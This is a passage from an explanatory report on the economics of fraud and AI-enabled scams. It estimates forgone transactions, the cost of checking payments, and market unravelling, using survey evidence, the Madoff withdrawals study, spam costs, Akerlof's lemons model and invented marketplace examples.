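People screen their calls and messages in much the same way. Anderson and colleagues do not quantify the genuine messages that people miss, but the same three steps apply. Suppose a clinic phones 10,000 patients whose test results need attention, and 1,000 of them ignore the call because they suspect a scam. The clinic reaches 950 of them by letter, at $2 each. The other 50 get treatment late, which costs each of them $500.

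(950 × $2) + (50 × $500) = $26,900

These numbers are invented, but in real cases, too, a few important messages probably account for most of the loss. The number of unanswered calls is therefore a poor guide to the cost. Many people also ignore unknown numbers because they dislike sales calls, so an estimate should include only people who would have answered if they had not feared fraud.

Genuine messages that a filter blocks count as a defence cost, and those that recipients are afraid to answer count as an indirect loss. An analyst who estimates both from one survey of missed messages can easily count the same message twice.

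### What people say and what they buy

The British calculations relied on people's own accounts of why they stayed away. In *Measuring the Influence of Perceived Cybercrime Risk on Online Service Avoidance*, Riek, Böhme and Moore (2015) examined where such caution comes from, using interviews with 17,773 internet users across the European Union, conducted for the European Commission in March 2012. About 18% of users said concern about cybercrime made them less likely to buy online, and 15% said the same of online banking.

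The researchers fitted a statistical model in which experience of cybercrime makes people perceive more risk, and perceived risk makes them avoid online services. The links were statistically clear but weak. Among people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, the tendency to avoid online shopping was about 0.17 standard deviations higher, and the tendency to avoid online banking was 0.09 higher. These coefficients can be used to compare how strongly perceived risk is linked to avoidance of each service, but nobody can convert them into a number of lost purchases.

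The most useful result for estimating costs is that avoidance does not rise and fall in step with victimisation. Among people who were not at all confident about buying and banking online, 27% said they were less likely to shop online, compared with 11% of very confident people. Yet 16% of the confident group had experienced online fraud at least occasionally, against 6% of the unconfident group, presumably because confident people spend more time online. An analyst therefore cannot assume that doubling the amount of fraud would double the number of people who stay away.

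The model could not correct for a weakness in the survey. Interviewers asked whether concern about cybercrime had changed people's behaviour, which suggested the explanation to them, and did not record what anyone bought. Two further rounds of interviews allowed a comparison of stated avoidance with use. *Analyzing Persistent Impact of Cybercrime on the Societal Level* (Riek, Abramova and Böhme, 2017) reports the results for all three years.

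| Share of EU internet users who | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry about online shopping fraud | 49% | 42% | 56% |
| Say cybercrime makes them less likely to buy online | 18% | 17% | 13% |
| Visit only websites they know and trust, because of cybercrime | 34% | 32% | 36% |
| Shop online | 53% | 50% | 57% |

Between 2012 and 2014, online shopping and worry about fraud both increased. The researchers suggest that some worried people keep buying online but only from websites they already know. If so, much of the avoidance people report is a change of seller, which costs far less than a lost purchase. The cost falls mainly on honest sellers who are not yet well known. Large, familiar websites gain customers, and the researchers point out that companies that benefit from the fear of fraud may have little incentive to fight it.

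More recent British evidence fits this explanation. In *The ripples of scams*, Strange, Leader and Niblett report a survey of 8,359 adults that the consumer organisation Which? commissioned in August and September 2025. In the previous year, 29% had fallen for a scam or seen it happen to a close friend or relative. Of this group, 73% gave safety as their main reason for shopping with well-known companies, compared with 59% of everyone else. Over five days, Which? also questioned 29 people who had experience of scams, and the change they discussed most was a move to trusted retailers. One had stopped buying from the unfamiliar sellers that Google suggested, although their prices had often been much lower.

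The 14-point difference is weak evidence of a causal effect. The people with experience of scams were younger and more likely to get their news from Facebook, so they may already have shopped differently. Even if scams caused the entire difference, they would have changed the main reason given by only about 4% of all adults (14% of 29%). The comparison also misses fear that both groups share. Most people with no recent experience of a scam already chose well-known companies for safety, and some of that caution may come from hearing about fraud. Which? does not report how many purchases moved or what that cost, and the researchers call for further work to confirm the effects.

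They also describe the £960 million that scam victims lost as a loss of legitimate economic activity. That money is a transfer to criminals. The figure doesn't measure the honest trade that fear prevented, which could be larger or smaller.

Statements about future behaviour are even less reliable. Abdulla (2025), in *Fifth of UK shoppers will quit buying online on cyberattack concerns*, reported a survey by the research company GlobalData after a series of attacks on retailers. A third of people aged 16 to 34 were considering buying less online or stopping altogether, but GlobalData's analyst expected convenience and choice to outweigh security concerns for most consumers.

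US sales figures show no retreat from online shopping. Americans spent $347.3 billion online in the third quarter of 2026, 10.4% more than a year earlier, while all retail sales grew by 5.6%, according to official figures reported in Nordqvist's *Nearly 18% of US retail sales were online in the third quarter* (2026). The online share was 17.9%, which implies about 17.1% a year before. Online sales accounted for nearly a third of the growth in retail sales, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026). Growth did slow within the year. Online sales rose by 1.6% from the second quarter to the third, after a 3.7% rise the quarter before, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). One slower quarter could have many causes, and the figures are not adjusted for inflation.

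These totals rule out a mass departure from online shopping, but a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. Suppose new fears of fraud prevented 1% of online purchases. Without those fears, annual growth would have been about 11.5% instead of 10.4%, but nobody could tell from the published series. Purchases that moved from an unknown website to Amazon would not lower the total.

### Withdrawals after the Madoff fraud

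To measure the effect of fear, researchers need to compare people who have become more afraid with similar people who have not. The collapse of Bernard Madoff's investment firm in December 2008 allowed such a comparison. Madoff had been running a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with money from later ones. *Trust Busting* (Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker, 2018) studied what happened afterwards to honest investment advisers unconnected to the scheme.

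They took the names and addresses of about 10,000 victims from court documents, and used official filings to see where 3,951 other advisers had their offices and clients. They left out every adviser known to have invested with Madoff. Then they compared advisers whose clients lived in states with many victims with those whose clients lived in states with few, before and after the collapse:

effect of the fraud = change for more exposed advisers − change for less exposed advisers

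This method, called difference-in-differences, removes anything that affected both groups equally, such as the general fall in share prices. It gives the right answer only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and there were two reasons to doubt that. The financial crisis, then at its height, hit some areas with many victims, such as Florida, especially hard. Madoff had also targeted older, wealthier Jewish investors, who might have reacted to a crisis differently from other people.

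The researchers dealt with the first problem partly by comparing advisers in the same county whose clients lived in different states, and by controlling for local house prices. For the second, they matched exposed advisers with unexposed ones in places of similar age, wealth and religious make-up. They also repeated the comparison for other years, including the stock market slump of the early 2000s. If clients in these places were simply more nervous, they should have withdrawn money then too. A significant fall appeared only after the Madoff fraud came to light.

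An adviser whose exposure was one standard deviation higher lost about 4.9% of the money it managed. Withdrawals from all advisers totaled about $363 billion, and there was no sign of the money returning over the following four years. Bank deposits rose by about 4%, or $97 billion, in postal districts where victims lived, so roughly 27% of the withdrawn money went into banks. The same increase in exposure raised an adviser's chance of going out of business in 2009 or 2010 from 2.7% to 3.9%. Advisers who also helped clients with financial planning, and so probably knew them better, avoided most of the withdrawals.

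The $363 billion still belonged to the investors. They lost the benefit of having it with an adviser: useful advice, and a better return than a bank would pay, after allowing for the extra risk and the adviser's fees. If this benefit was worth 1 cent a year on each dollar, the loss would be $3.6 billion a year, or about $15 billion over four years, which is less than the $17 billion the court ordered in restitution. The 1 cent is a guess, but even at several times that amount, the indirect loss would be far less than 21 times the restitution, the ratio implied by counting the whole $363 billion as a loss.

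Measuring the loss by actual returns would also be a mistake. American shares rose by about 28% in 2009, so anyone who sold early that year and put the money in a bank missed a large gain. But the buyers of those shares made that gain, so for society it was mostly a transfer. The lasting damage is that people hold investments that suit them less well and sound firms close.

The $363 billion estimate would be too low if trust in advisers fell everywhere, because the method measures only differences between places. It would be too high if clients moved money from exposed advisers to unexposed ones, since the comparison would count that money twice, as a loss to one group and a gain to the other.

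The Madoff case also differs from most AI-enabled fraud. It was a single, enormous and famous fraud by a former chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange, whereas automation is likely to produce many small frauds by strangers. Still, bank deposits rose only within about ten miles of a victim, which Gurun and colleagues take as a sign that fear spread more through personal contacts than through the media. If fear of ordinary scams spreads the same way, many small frauds could frighten a great many people, because nearly everyone would know a victim.

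### An experiment on beliefs about fraud

Beliefs about how common fraud is may prevent more trade than fraud itself does. In the hypothetical marketplace, a buyer gains $12 from an honest sale and loses $100 in a fraudulent one, so buying is worthwhile as long as the chance of fraud is below about 11%. The true chance is 3%, so a buyer who knew it would keep buying, but one who had read alarming stories and guessed 15% would leave.

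*Effects of Fraud on Digital Services Use* (Barasa, 2026) describes an experiment in Kenya that directly tests whether beliefs about fraud change behaviour. The plan is to assign about 3,500 adults at random to five groups of roughly 700. One group receives information meant to make them think scam attempts are common, and another receives information meant to make them think they are rare. A third group receives feedback suggesting that they are good at spotting fraudulent messages, and a fourth receives feedback suggesting that they are bad at it. The fifth group receives neither information nor feedback. Because the assignment is random, later differences between the groups should come from what they were told and not from age, wealth or experience.

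The researchers will ask participants which digital services they expect to use and will also observe their behaviour. Some participants may later receive a genuine offer by text message, and the researchers will record whether they respond and complete the activity. If people who believe that scams are common ignore more genuine offers than others do, the difference will measure forgone transactions without relying on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Participants will also respond to a simulated or suspected fraud attempt, which should show whether caution protects them or just makes them ignore all messages.

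The experiment runs until February 2027 and has no results yet. It may miss modest effects. If about 20% of people normally accept the offer, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points with groups of 700, but not a difference of two points. Converting the result into money will require an estimate of what the missed offer was worth. Kenyans' reactions to text messages may also be a poor guide to how Americans choose an online shop.

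### Fear that existed before generative AI

Most of the evidence on avoidance predates current generative AI tools. In 2010, 14% of British consumers said they had avoided buying online, and in 2012 about 18% of European internet users said they were less likely to buy online. An analyst who found similar percentages today and attributed them entirely to AI would overstate its effect, because people have had these fears for more than a decade.

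A recent increase in worry about fraud would not prove that generative AI caused it, because worry has risen and fallen sharply without generative AI. In the European surveys, the share of people worried about online shopping fraud fell by seven percentage points and then rose by nearly 14 within three years, while the share who had experienced it stayed between 10% and 13%.

It is also easy to blame a threat in the news for transactions that people skipped for other reasons. A Wired-Gov article about one of the European surveys noted that 70% of internet users felt able to shop or bank online but only about 50% did, and it attributed the gap to cybercrime. Some of those who didn't may have preferred shops or had no need for online banking.

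The AI-attributable share of fraud losses cannot replace the missing figure. Fear can grow faster than losses if fake voices and videos attract a lot of publicity, or more slowly if victims do not realise that a fraudster used AI. As with fraud itself, the estimate should count only what AI adds. Suppose that people in the invented marketplace avoid 8% of purchases but would have avoided 3% without AI. AI then accounts for the other 5%, which costs $5.5 million. At the same average loss of $11 per purchase, using the full 8% would give $8.8 million and overstate AI's effect by 60%.

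The 3% is hard to estimate. Repeating a survey question from before 2022 would at least give a baseline, though other causes could still explain any change. A better approach would be to adapt the Kenyan design by telling some people about AI-enabled scams and others about older kinds, then recording how many genuine offers each group turns down.

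## Estimating the cost of checking

Many people who fear fraud still go ahead with a purchase or payment but check it first, by calling the supplier back, asking for identification or looking up the seller. The verification overhead is the time, money and delay these checks add. Checks leave more evidence than forgone transactions, because somebody usually pays for them or remembers making them. It is harder to tell how much of the checking is due to fraud, and how much of that is due to AI.

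### When a check pays

A check on a payment is worth making if

chance of fraud × loss avoided > cost of the check + cost of its false alarms

The loss avoided is the sum at risk multiplied by the proportion of frauds that the check catches. A false alarm occurs when the check treats an honest payment as fraudulent. Staff and customers then spend time sorting it out, and sometimes the sale falls through.

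False alarms are a large part of the cost of checking because fraud is rare. The Federal Reserve's report on debit cards, *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs* (2025), gives the proportion of fraud in three groups of payments. The table below applies a hypothetical test to a million payments in each group. The test catches 99% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags only 1% of honest ones.

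| Debit payments | Share fraudulent | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Frauds as a share of all flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that traditionally used PINs | 0.03% | 297 | 9,997 | 3% |
| Networks that traditionally used signatures | 0.12% | 1,188 | 9,988 | 11% |
| Prepaid cards | 1.12% | 11,088 | 9,888 | 53% |

The signature networks carry most American debit payments, and about nine in ten of the payments flagged there would be honest. The test is as accurate there as it is with prepaid cards, but a larger share of its flags are wrong because the signature networks have far more honest payments for each fraudulent one.

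Whether the test is worth running on the signature networks depends on how the bank follows up on flagged payments. The Federal Reserve's figures imply that the average fraudulent payment there is about $70, so catching 1,188 of them saves roughly $83,000. Suppose that running the test and dealing with the real frauds costs $10,000, and that each false alarm leads to a ten-minute phone call. The call takes $5 of a bank employee's time, which brings the bank's total cost to about $60,000, less than the savings. But the call also takes $4 of the customer's time, at $24 an hour, and including that raises the total to about $100,000, more than the savings. If the bank instead sent a text message that a customer could answer in 15 seconds, the customer's time would cost 10 cents per false alarm and the test would easily be worth running.

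Generative AI can make checking either more or less worthwhile. If fraud on these networks tripled and the test worked as well as before, about 26% of flagged payments would be fraudulent instead of 11%, and checking would be a better investment. But AI also helps criminals imitate honest customers. If fraud tripled and the bank had to flag 5% of honest payments instead of 1% to keep catching 99% of frauds, it would stop 3,564 frauds worth about $249,000 and raise 49,820 false alarms. Staff time for those false alarms would also cost about $249,000, so the bank would gain nothing even before counting the cost of the test or its customers' time.

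### What to count

An accountant told Gallup that when their workplace sends a large payment, one person gets the details from the company being paid and someone else calls that company to confirm them. An estimate of this cost should include the time of the person who answers the call, even though that person works for a different company. The list below gives the main costs of checking and the mistakes an analyst can easily make with each.

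| Cost | How to estimate it | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and software | Hours × wage, plus licences and equipment | Including staff and systems that mostly do other work |
| Call-backs and second approvals | Payments × minutes × wage | Counting only one end of the call |
| Identity checks | People checked × cost of each check | Including checks that the law already required |
| Delay | Days held up × loss per day | Counting interest that moves from one firm to another |
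| Ordinary people's time | Occasions × minutes × value of time | Leaving it out because nobody is paid for it |

Delay is the least obvious of these costs. If a firm pays a $20,000 invoice a day late, the supplier loses about $2.70 in interest at 5% a year, but the firm gains the same amount. The delay destroys value only if it holds something up, for instance if the supplier won't release a part that a factory needs. A security measure can also be expensive when it interrupts many people at once. Anderson and colleagues cite a report that each time Google updated the core of the operating system on its employees' computers, restarting them cost over $1 million in lost productivity.

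An analyst also has to separate one-off costs from recurring ones. If a firm spends $3 million on an identity system that lasts five years, and $400,000 a year to run it, the annual cost is $1 million, ignoring interest. Reporting the first year's $3.4 million as the annual cost would overstate it more than threefold. If the firm had planned to replace its old system in two years anyway, AI has only made it spend most of the purchase price sooner.

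According to Anderson and colleagues, a German call centre for people with infected computers cost about €2 million to set up and run for a year, and in that year it notified 315,518 people. The average of a little over €6 per person includes set-up costs, so it overstates the cost of notifying one more person. The centre already existed, and under 1% of those notified needed help by phone.

### What banks and other organisations spend

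Some recent official figures are available for banks, though none covers everything in the table above. Under US rules, a large bank that meets certain fraud-prevention standards may add up to 1 cent to the fee it charges on each debit payment, according to the Federal Reserve. The fee rules covered about 61% of the 100.7 billion debit payments in 2023, so this charge could have raised at most about $620 million. That is the most banks could have passed on to merchants, and they may have spent more or less than this on prevention. For comparison, fraud on large banks' cards took about 18 cents of every $100 spent, or roughly 8 cents per payment on average.

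The Home Office's broader estimate for England and Wales puts the combined cost of precautions and the response to fraud at 80 pence for each pound of harm to victims. That ratio is probably too low because it leaves out what individuals spend on protecting themselves.

Comparable official figures for insurers and employers are hard to find. Security companies publish many estimates, but Ross Anderson, the lead author of the 2012 study, told MIT Technology Review that many private-sector reports are "basically marketing brochures" from organisations with an interest in scaring people. An estimate based on wages and the minutes spent checking is easier to verify than a vendor's total.

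Suppose an employer now spends three extra minutes checking each expense claim because AI can forge receipts. At $30 an hour, that costs $1.50 per claim, or $30,000 a year for 20,000 claims. If 1% of receipts are forged and the check catches all of them without false alarms, checking saves more than it costs only for claims above $150. Checking a $12 lunch claim therefore loses money, unless the checks also deter cheating. The same calculation applies to an insurer that examines photographs of damaged cars, but the amounts are larger.

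### The time cost of scam attempts

Most of the people who deal with scam attempts are not at work, and no payroll records their time. In Gallup's survey, 41% of American adults said they met attempted scams at least once a day in 2025, mostly through email, phone calls and social media. That is about 110 million people. If each of them dealt with exactly one attempt a day, they would have dealt with 40 billion in a year:

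267 million adults × 41% × 365 days ≈ 40 billion attempts

Gallup did not ask how long people spent on each attempt, so the rest of the calculation depends on assumptions. The table uses three guesses for the time and two for its value. The lower value reflects that people may value their free time at less than they could earn by working.

| Time per attempt | Total time per year | Cost at $12 an hour | Cost at $24 an hour |
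|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 111 million hours | $1.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 30 seconds | 333 million hours | $4.0 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 2 minutes | 1.3 billion hours | $16 billion | $32 billion |

A person can delete an obvious fake in ten seconds, but checking a plausible message from a bank might take several minutes. At 30 seconds per message, each of these people loses about three hours a year. The total cost of $4 billion to $8 billion is small next to the $68 billion that victims lost. Even that total may be too high, because it values all of this time at an hourly rate, and a person who deletes a text while waiting for a bus gives up almost nothing.

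Other omissions make the estimate too low. It ignores the 59% of adults who meet scams less than daily, and counts only one attempt a day for people who may get several. It also leaves out the time people spend checking genuine messages. One man told Gallup that his mother, who had lost money to a scam text, now asks the family about every text that seems to come from a bank. She may wait from the morning until he gets home from school to ask him. If the 110 million people also spent 30 seconds a day checking one genuine message, the cost would double.

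If a tenth of the attempts would not have happened without AI, AI would account for $800 million of an $8 billion total. An analyst should also check whether other studies already include checking time. Anderson and colleagues, for example, count attention lost to spam as a direct loss, so adding a separate estimate of checking time to their figures could count the same minutes twice.

### Spam as a precedent

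Spam is the best-known case in which protection cost far more than criminals earned. One botnet made $2.7 million while the world spent over $1 billion on spam prevention. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide.

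Besides filters, the $20 billion covers the time people waste on junk mail, the important messages they miss, and servers with more than five times the capacity that email would need without spam, according to a passage from the paper that Hern (2012) quotes in *The economics of spam*. It is unclear whether the figure is for the United States or the whole world. The paper's abstract refers to American firms and consumers, but MIT Technology Review described the $20 billion as a cost to the world. If the figure is only for the United States, the worldwide ratio is higher than 100 to 1.

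The ratio also depends heavily on how the spammers' gains are measured. The $1 billion spent on prevention was about 125 times what spammers themselves earned. But Anderson and colleagues put the annual sales of unlicensed online pharmacies, which accounted for most spam advertising, at up to $288 million, and prevention spending was only about three and a half times that amount. Neither figure measures victims' losses. When one of their research groups placed hundreds of test orders with such pharmacies, all but a handful arrived, so many customers got something for their money.

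Clayton (2020), who co-wrote the 2012 study, summed up its results in a conference talk as about $100 per person spent on defence and 10 cents per person lost to "cybercrime" in the narrow sense. A repeat of the study in 2019 gave much the same result. The same defences also protect against older frauds that have moved online, such as bank fraud, which Clayton put at tens of dollars per person. With those losses included, spending on defence is at most ten times the losses, rather than 1,000 times.

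The spam figures are therefore better used to estimate a cost per message or per email account, which can then be applied to the number of extra messages that AI produces. Multiplying AI-related losses of $3 billion to $8 billion by 100, to get an indirect cost of $300 billion to $800 billion, would be a mistake because the cost of filtering depends on how many messages there are. Spammers sent enormous numbers of messages for each sale, while a fraudster who takes $4,000 from a victim can make the same money from far fewer messages.

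A high ratio of defence spending to remaining losses does not prove that the money was wasted. Rao and Reiley note that spam would have cost far more if firms had not invested in technology to stop it. The right comparison is between the cost of a defence and the losses that would have occurred without it. Those losses are unknown, and the remaining losses are a poor guide to them.

### A survey in six countries

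Consumers also spend time and money protecting themselves. Riek, Böhme and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating the costs of consumer-facing cybercrime*, surveyed 6,394 adult internet users in Germany, Estonia, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and the United Kingdom between July and October 2015. They asked about seven crimes, including scams, online shopping fraud and the theft of bank details. Victims reported the money and time they had lost in the worst case of the past five years. All respondents reported how much they had spent on protection software over five years, and how long they had spent learning about it and installing it over the past year. The researchers multiplied that time by five and valued all the hours at each country's median hourly earnings.

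The table gives the averages per internet user over five years. Protection cost between three and eight times as much as victims lost.

| Country | Money spent on protection | Value of time spent on protection | Victims' losses, including time | Ratio of protection to losses | Ratio recalculated with means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | €75 | €188 | €32 | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| Italy | €50 | €132 | €23 | 7.8 | 3.7 |
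| Germany | €80 | €252 | €49 | 6.8 | 3.5 |
| Poland | €49 | €47 | €17 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| United Kingdom | €106 | €122 | €50 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Estonia | €14 | €27 | €14 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

For the published ratios in the fifth column, the researchers estimated losses from each crime by multiplying the chance of losing money by the median loss, because a few huge losses can distort a mean. Among scam victims who lost money, the mean was over €1,000 and the median €176, and much of the difference came from one person who had lost €30,000. But as with Gallup's estimate, a country's total losses depend on the mean. The last column recalculates the ratios using the survey's means for both losses and spending. They fall by about half or more, but protection still costs more than the crimes in every country.

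Much of the protection was also aimed at malware (harmful software), which Riek and colleagues left out of victims' losses because it often serves as a step towards other crimes. Antivirus programs exist mainly to stop malware, and 49% to 68% of respondents, depending on the country, had found it on their computers. Leaving it out of the losses avoids double counting, but the estimate then includes the full cost of preventing infections and omits the cost of cleaning up infected computers.

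Time makes up most of the protection cost everywhere except Poland, and people reported it in broad bands such as one to ten hours. A person who spent two hours would have been counted as spending about five and a half. Multiplying one year's time by five is reasonable if that year was normal, because someone who installed a program that year may not do so again, but other people will.

The survey is useful evidence that ordinary people's time can be the largest cost of protection. But its ratios are not suitable multipliers for AI-enabled fraud, because antivirus software does little against a scammer who asks for money in a cloned voice, and checking a caller's identity takes time on every call.

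### Why firms check too much or too little

Firms decide how much to check by weighing only the costs and losses they bear themselves, although other people bear much of both. In 2023, merchants absorbed 49.9% of the losses from debit card fraud at large American banks, the banks 28.3% and cardholders 21.8%, according to the Federal Reserve. A bank that stops a $100 fraud therefore saves about $28. If stopping it costs $40, the bank has no financial reason to do so, even though merchants and cardholders would save about $72.

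The incentive has weakened. In 2011 the banks absorbed 59.8% of the losses, and cardholders less than 2%. Over the same period, fraud rose from 7.8 cents to 17.6 cents per $100 of spending. The weaker incentive did not necessarily cause this rise, since far more payments now take place online, where a thief doesn't need the card itself.

The same bank can also check too much. Suppose a different check costs the bank $20 for every $100 fraud it stops, and its false alarms cost honest customers and merchants $90. The bank gains $8 and adopts the check, but everyone affected except the criminal together spends $110 to save $100. Employers and insurers can also check too much when applicants and customers do the extra work of proving who they are.

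Stolen money is a transfer from victim to thief, so an analyst who counts only destroyed value can't justify a check by the money it saves. The analyst has to justify it by the other harm it prevents, such as victims' distress and the honest sales that fraud displaces.

Some spending would happen even without fraud, and counting it overstates the cost of defence. Anderson and colleagues estimated the cost of securing card payments from the sales of one manufacturer, which sold $907 million of payment terminals in 2010 and held 38% of the market. This implied sales of $2.4 billion for the whole industry. They guessed that complete systems, including installation and software, cost about three times as much. But shops need terminals to take payments at all, so the researchers attributed only $2.4 billion, a third of the total, to security. That share is a judgement, and another expert might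 have chosen a fifth or a half.

An estimate must also separate the spending caused by generative AI from spending that would have happened anyway. A bank that buys a new fraud detection system in 2026 would probably have bought something similar without generative AI, perhaps a cheaper version or a few years later. Only the difference in price and timing is a cost of AI.

### Two extra minutes per sale

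After 500,000 buyers stay away from the invented marketplace, 9.5 million sales remain. Suppose that, because of AI-generated listings, each buyer spends two minutes longer on checking the seller, and that their time is worth $24 an hour:

9.5 million sales × 2 minutes × $24 an hour = $7.6 million

Each check costs only 80 cents, but all the checks together cost more than the $5.5 million lost when buyers stayed away. Adding the $4 million of surplus that fraudulent sales displaced brings the total value destroyed to $17.1 million, assuming for now that the checks don't reduce fraud.

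The buyers are behaving sensibly. When 1% of sales were fraudulent, a buyer lost an average of $1 per purchase, so an 80-cent check was worth making only if it caught at least four frauds in five. Now that the rate is about 3%, the average loss is about $3, and the check is worth making if it catches little more than a quarter of frauds. Checks will also flag some honest sellers by mistake, which would raise that threshold.

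The $7.6 million is a recurring cost, but it may shrink. Buyers who return to a seller don't need to repeat the two-minute check, and the marketplace could check each seller once for all buyers. If it spent $10 million on a system that lasted five years and halved buyers' checking time, it would replace $3.8 million of their costs each year with $2 million of its own. The marketplace would have to find a way to charge for the system, because the savings would go to buyers.

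## When honest buyers and sellers leave

When a buyer stays away from the invented marketplace, it loses a purchase. The damage is greater if that absence gives other people a reason to leave too, because departures can then continue until little honest trade is left. Economists call this unravelling, and it could turn modest indirect losses into very large ones. Ferrara fears an extreme form of it, in which people stop believing digital evidence altogether. The likelihood of unravelling depends on how much fraud a market can withstand and on whether the company that runs it gains or loses by letting fraud continue.

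### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof's 1970 article explains how a market can disappear even though everyone in it would like to trade. Buyers cannot judge quality, so prices fall and honest sellers leave. Economists now call this a lemons market, after the American slang for a bad car. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awards the Nobel prize in economics, described the article as probably the single most important contribution to the economics of information.

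In Akerlof's example, the owner of a used car knows how good it is and the buyer does not. In a dollar version of the example, owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, with equal numbers at every value. Each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner, so a car that its owner values at $10,000 is worth $15,000 to a buyer. If buyers could see the quality, every car would be worth selling.

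Because buyers can't tell the cars apart, all of them sell at the same price. Suppose it starts at $20,000. Every owner is happy to sell, but the average car is worth only $15,000 to a buyer, so nobody pays $20,000 and the price drops to $15,000. Owners whose cars are worth more than that now keep them. The average car still on sale is worth $7,500 to its owner and $11,250 to a buyer, and the price has to drop again. At any price p:

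average value to the owners still selling = p ÷ 2

value of the average car to a buyer = 1.5 × (p ÷ 2) = 0.75p

At any price, a buyer would get only 75 cents' worth of car for each dollar, so nobody trades. No one loses money to a cheat, but buyers and sellers miss out on the gains they would have shared, which average $5,000 per car.

The market collapses completely because of the numbers Akerlof chose. If each car were worth more than twice as much to a buyer as to its owner, buyers would get more than a dollar's worth for each dollar and every car could find a buyer. Akerlof picked used cars because they are easy to picture, not because the example is realistic. In other markets too, trade can continue despite a lot of uncertainty about quality if the gain from trade is large, but not if it is small.

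### How much fraud a market can bear

Fraud is a simpler case than bad cars, because the buyer gets either an honest item or nothing. In the invented marketplace, an honest item is worth $112 to its buyer, so:

most a buyer will pay = $112 × (1 − fraudulent share)

| Fraudulent share | Most a buyer will pay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $110.88 | Trade at $100 |
| 3% | $108.64 | Trade at $100 |
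| 10.7% | $100.00 | Buyers only just accept $100 |
| 15% | $95.20 | Trade only if the price falls |
| 17.9% | $92.00 | Sellers only just accept the price |
| 20% | $89.60 | No trade |

If the fraud rate rises above 10.7% (the earlier limit of about 11%), trade can continue only at a lower price, which reduces the $8 that sellers make. Above 17.9%, buyers will not pay the $92 that honest sellers need, and the market closes. Fraud in this marketplace is at 3%, so it would have to grow more than threefold before the price had to fall, and about sixfold before trade ended.

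The margin is this wide because the surplus is $20 on a $100 item. If the item were worth only $102 to the buyer and $98 to the seller, the market would close at 3.9%. The most exposed goods are therefore those that many sellers offer at nearly the same price and that buyers value only slightly above that price.

Real buyers also differ. Someone in the invented marketplace who values the item at $102 would buy if 1% of sales were fraudulent but not if 3% were. Such buyers leave long before the market is in danger, but they also have the least to gain by staying. The calculation applies to buyers who care only about the average outcome. A buyer who can't afford to lose $100 will leave sooner.

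### Sellers who leave one by one

So far every honest seller has had the same minimum price. In practice, a seller with a better item usually needs more for it, or can sell it elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 honest sellers in five equal groups. The lowest group needs at least $84 for an item worth $104 to a buyer. Each group above it needs $4 more for an item worth $4 more, so the top group needs $100 for an item worth $120. The average minimum price is still $92, and the average value to a buyer is still $112.

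With 12 fraudulent listings alongside these 100 honest ones, the average listing is worth exactly $100 to a buyer, and everyone stays. The table shows what happens with 15 fraudulent listings if the fraudsters do not leave.

| Honest sellers left | Fraudulent share | Most a buyer will pay | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.0% | $97.39 | Sellers who need $100 |
| 80 | 15.8% | $92.63 | Sellers who need $96 |
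| 60 | 20.0% | $86.40 | Sellers who need $92 or $88 |
| 20 | 42.9% | $59.43 | Sellers who need $84 |

The best sellers leave first, and each departure lowers the average quality of the remaining items and raises the share of listings that are fraudulent. This market does not survive 13% fraud, although a market of identical sellers could have. Even a thirteenth fraudulent listing would be enough to empty it.

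The market survives if fraudsters leave at the same rate as honest sellers, so that the fraudsters' share stays at 13.0%. The price then settles at $93.91 and 60 honest sellers stay, but buyers lose the best two-fifths of what was on offer.

Fraudsters have less reason to leave than honest sellers do. An honest seller leaves when the price no longer covers the cost of the item, but a fraudster supplies no item, so a sale at $60 is still nearly all profit. Generative AI adds to this advantage by reducing the work of writing the listing and answering the buyer. A fraudster may still leave if the remaining buyers are too few or too careful, so neither version of the example is a forecast.

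Extrapolation is also risky in this kind of market. An analyst who watched fraud rise from 3 listings to 12 would see no honest sellers leave and might conclude that fraud doesn't affect who stays.

### How a platform spreads the damage

A platform is a company's website or app where many sellers trade. A customer cheated by one seller there may stop using the whole platform, whereas a customer cheated by a shopkeeper can go to the shop next door. Akerlof noted that when buyers judge goods by a group's average, the rewards for good quality go mainly to the group rather than to the seller who provides it. The harm from bad quality is also spread across the group.

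The economists Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis studied this effect at eBay in 2015. They found that buyers may judge the entire site by a single transaction, so a bad seller harms every other seller. They tracked whether buyers came back, which is a better guide than feedback scores because an unhappy buyer may leave without complaining. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) cites Nosko and Tadelis's finding that promoting higher-quality sellers leaves people better off.

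Suppose that one in five victims in the invented marketplace never returns, and that each of them would have made five more purchases a year from honest sellers. Honest sellers would then lose 300,000 purchases a year because of the 300,000 fraudulent sales, and AI would account for two-thirds of that loss. An analyst who has already estimated how many purchases people avoid out of fear should not add these to the total, because many of those people are former victims.

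Departures also have knock-on effects. Sellers want buyers and buyers want choice, so each group has less reason to stay when the other shrinks. If a 1% fall in the number of buyers makes some fraction *a* of 1% of sellers leave, and a 1% fall in sellers makes a fraction *b* of 1% of buyers leave, then:

total fall in buyers = first fall ÷ (1 − a × b)

If both fractions are one half, an initial 5% fall in buyers grows to 6.7%. If both are nine-tenths, it grows to 26%. If the product of the two fractions reached one, the departures would not stop. In the invented marketplace, the milder case would add about 167,000 missing purchases to the 500,000 already counted. At the earlier average loss of $11 each, the additional missing purchases would be worth about $1.8 million. The running total of $17.1 million excludes this amount because the fractions are pure guesses and differ greatly between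 platforms. A shopper may hardly notice that a site with a million sellers has lost a few thousand, but a dating service in a small town might not survive the loss of a few hundred members.

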